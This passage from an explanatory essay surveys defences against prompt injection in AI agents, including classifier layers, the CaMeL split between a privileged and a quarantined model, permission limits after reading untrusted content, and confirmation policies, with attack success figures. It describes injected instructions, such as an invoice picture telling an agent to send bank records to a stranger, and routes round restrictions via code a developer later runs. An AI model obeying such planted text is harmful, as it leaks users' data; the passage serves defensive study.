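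The quality of the layers matters as well as their number. Anthropic found that its old safeguards for a browser extension lowered the attack success rate against Claude Opus 4.5 only from 8.0% to 7.6%, while improved safeguards lowered it to 1.4%.

But the layers may fail together, because wording that misleads the model may also mislead a classifier. The attacks in the browser test were developed against an older model, and nobody had adapted them to auto mode. Classifiers that inspect incoming material cut the stronger coding attacker's success rate against Fable 5.1 from 57% to 13% per attempt, but the attacker still succeeded at least once in 36 of the 40 scenarios.

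Most real attackers don't get 200 attempts at a scenario they have trained on, and repeated failures may expose them. Layered filtering is therefore a reasonable defence for an agent that summarises web pages. For an agent that can transfer money, even a low attack success rate may be too high, and it is better to limit what the agent can do, with a limit that holds even when the model follows the attacker's instructions.

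### Keeping untrusted pictures away from decisions

CaMeL, a design that Debenedetti and colleagues published in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), provides such a limit by dividing the work between two models. Suppose a user asks an agent to read the total on a photographed invoice and email it to their accountant:

1. A privileged model reads the user's request, but not the picture, and writes a short program. The program reads the total, looks up the accountant's address in the contacts and sends the email.
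2. A quarantined model reads the picture and returns the total. It has no tools.
3. An interpreter, here an ordinary program, runs the steps and records where each value came from.
4. Before the email goes out, the interpreter checks a security policy, which might allow the total to go only to an address from the user's contacts.

If the invoice also contains an instruction to send the user's bank records to a stranger, the quarantined model may try to obey it, but it can't send anything or add a step to the program. This is true however faint or persuasive the text is, and it would also be true of a perturbation.

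Debenedetti and colleagues tested CaMeL on AgentDojo, a benchmark that *GitInject* describes as having 97 user tasks and 629 security tests in simulated applications. CaMeL completed 77% of the tasks with its security guarantees, compared with 84% for an undefended agent, and used nearly three times as many tokens. *Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stopped nearly all the benchmark's injection attacks.

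CaMeL protects the agent's choice of actions better than the information it uses. *Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (2026) distinguishes attacks on *control flow*, which give the agent a different task, from attacks on *data flow*, which feed it false answers while it does the right one. A false total on the invoice would pass through CaMeL and reach the accountant. A false diagnosis written on a scan would also pass through if the user had asked for a report on it.

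The guarantee also depends on deciding correctly what to trust. If a system like CaMeL trusted a stranger's configuration file, as the coding agents in *GitInject* did, the attacker's words would reach the model that writes the plan. AgentDojo might not reveal such a problem. *GitInject* compared it with real software pipelines and found that it missed 10 of the 14 attacks that worked, because it did not simulate details such as where the pipeline stored passwords.

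Agents that operate a computer through screenshots are harder to divide in this way, because they normally look at the screen before choosing each action. Foerster and colleagues (2026) had the privileged model write the whole plan in advance, with branches for what might appear on the screen. Their system kept up to 57% of the performance of leading models. An attacker could still use a misleading screen to send the agent down the wrong branch, but could not add a branch to the plan.

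A simpler approach is to take away some of an agent's permissions once it has read something untrusted. Injection is most dangerous when an agent can access private data, read untrusted content and send information out, a combination that Willison calls the "lethal trifecta". After an agent opens a stranger's picture, the surrounding software could block outgoing messages until the user approves them. Approval works only if the user notices what is wrong with the request. GitInject points out that approving an entire run in advance restores the original risk.

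Rules that the model must apply itself are weaker than a block in the surrounding software. OpenAI gives its agents a policy on when to ask for confirmation. In workplace tests with ambiguous instructions and complex permissions, the policy reduced harmful outcomes from 18.8% to 8.0% for GPT-5.6 Sol, but only from 3.4% to 3.0% for GPT-6 Astra. Astra's rate of data leaks was 4.3% without the policy and 4.5% with it.

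Restrictions can also miss indirect routes. Liu and colleagues found that blocking an assistant's access to the command line did not fully protect developers, because the assistant could still write harmful commands into source code that the developer later ran. Ghostcommit similarly got secrets out through code that the developer published. Keeping those secrets off the machine where the agent worked would have stopped the theft even if the model had followed all the instructions in the picture.
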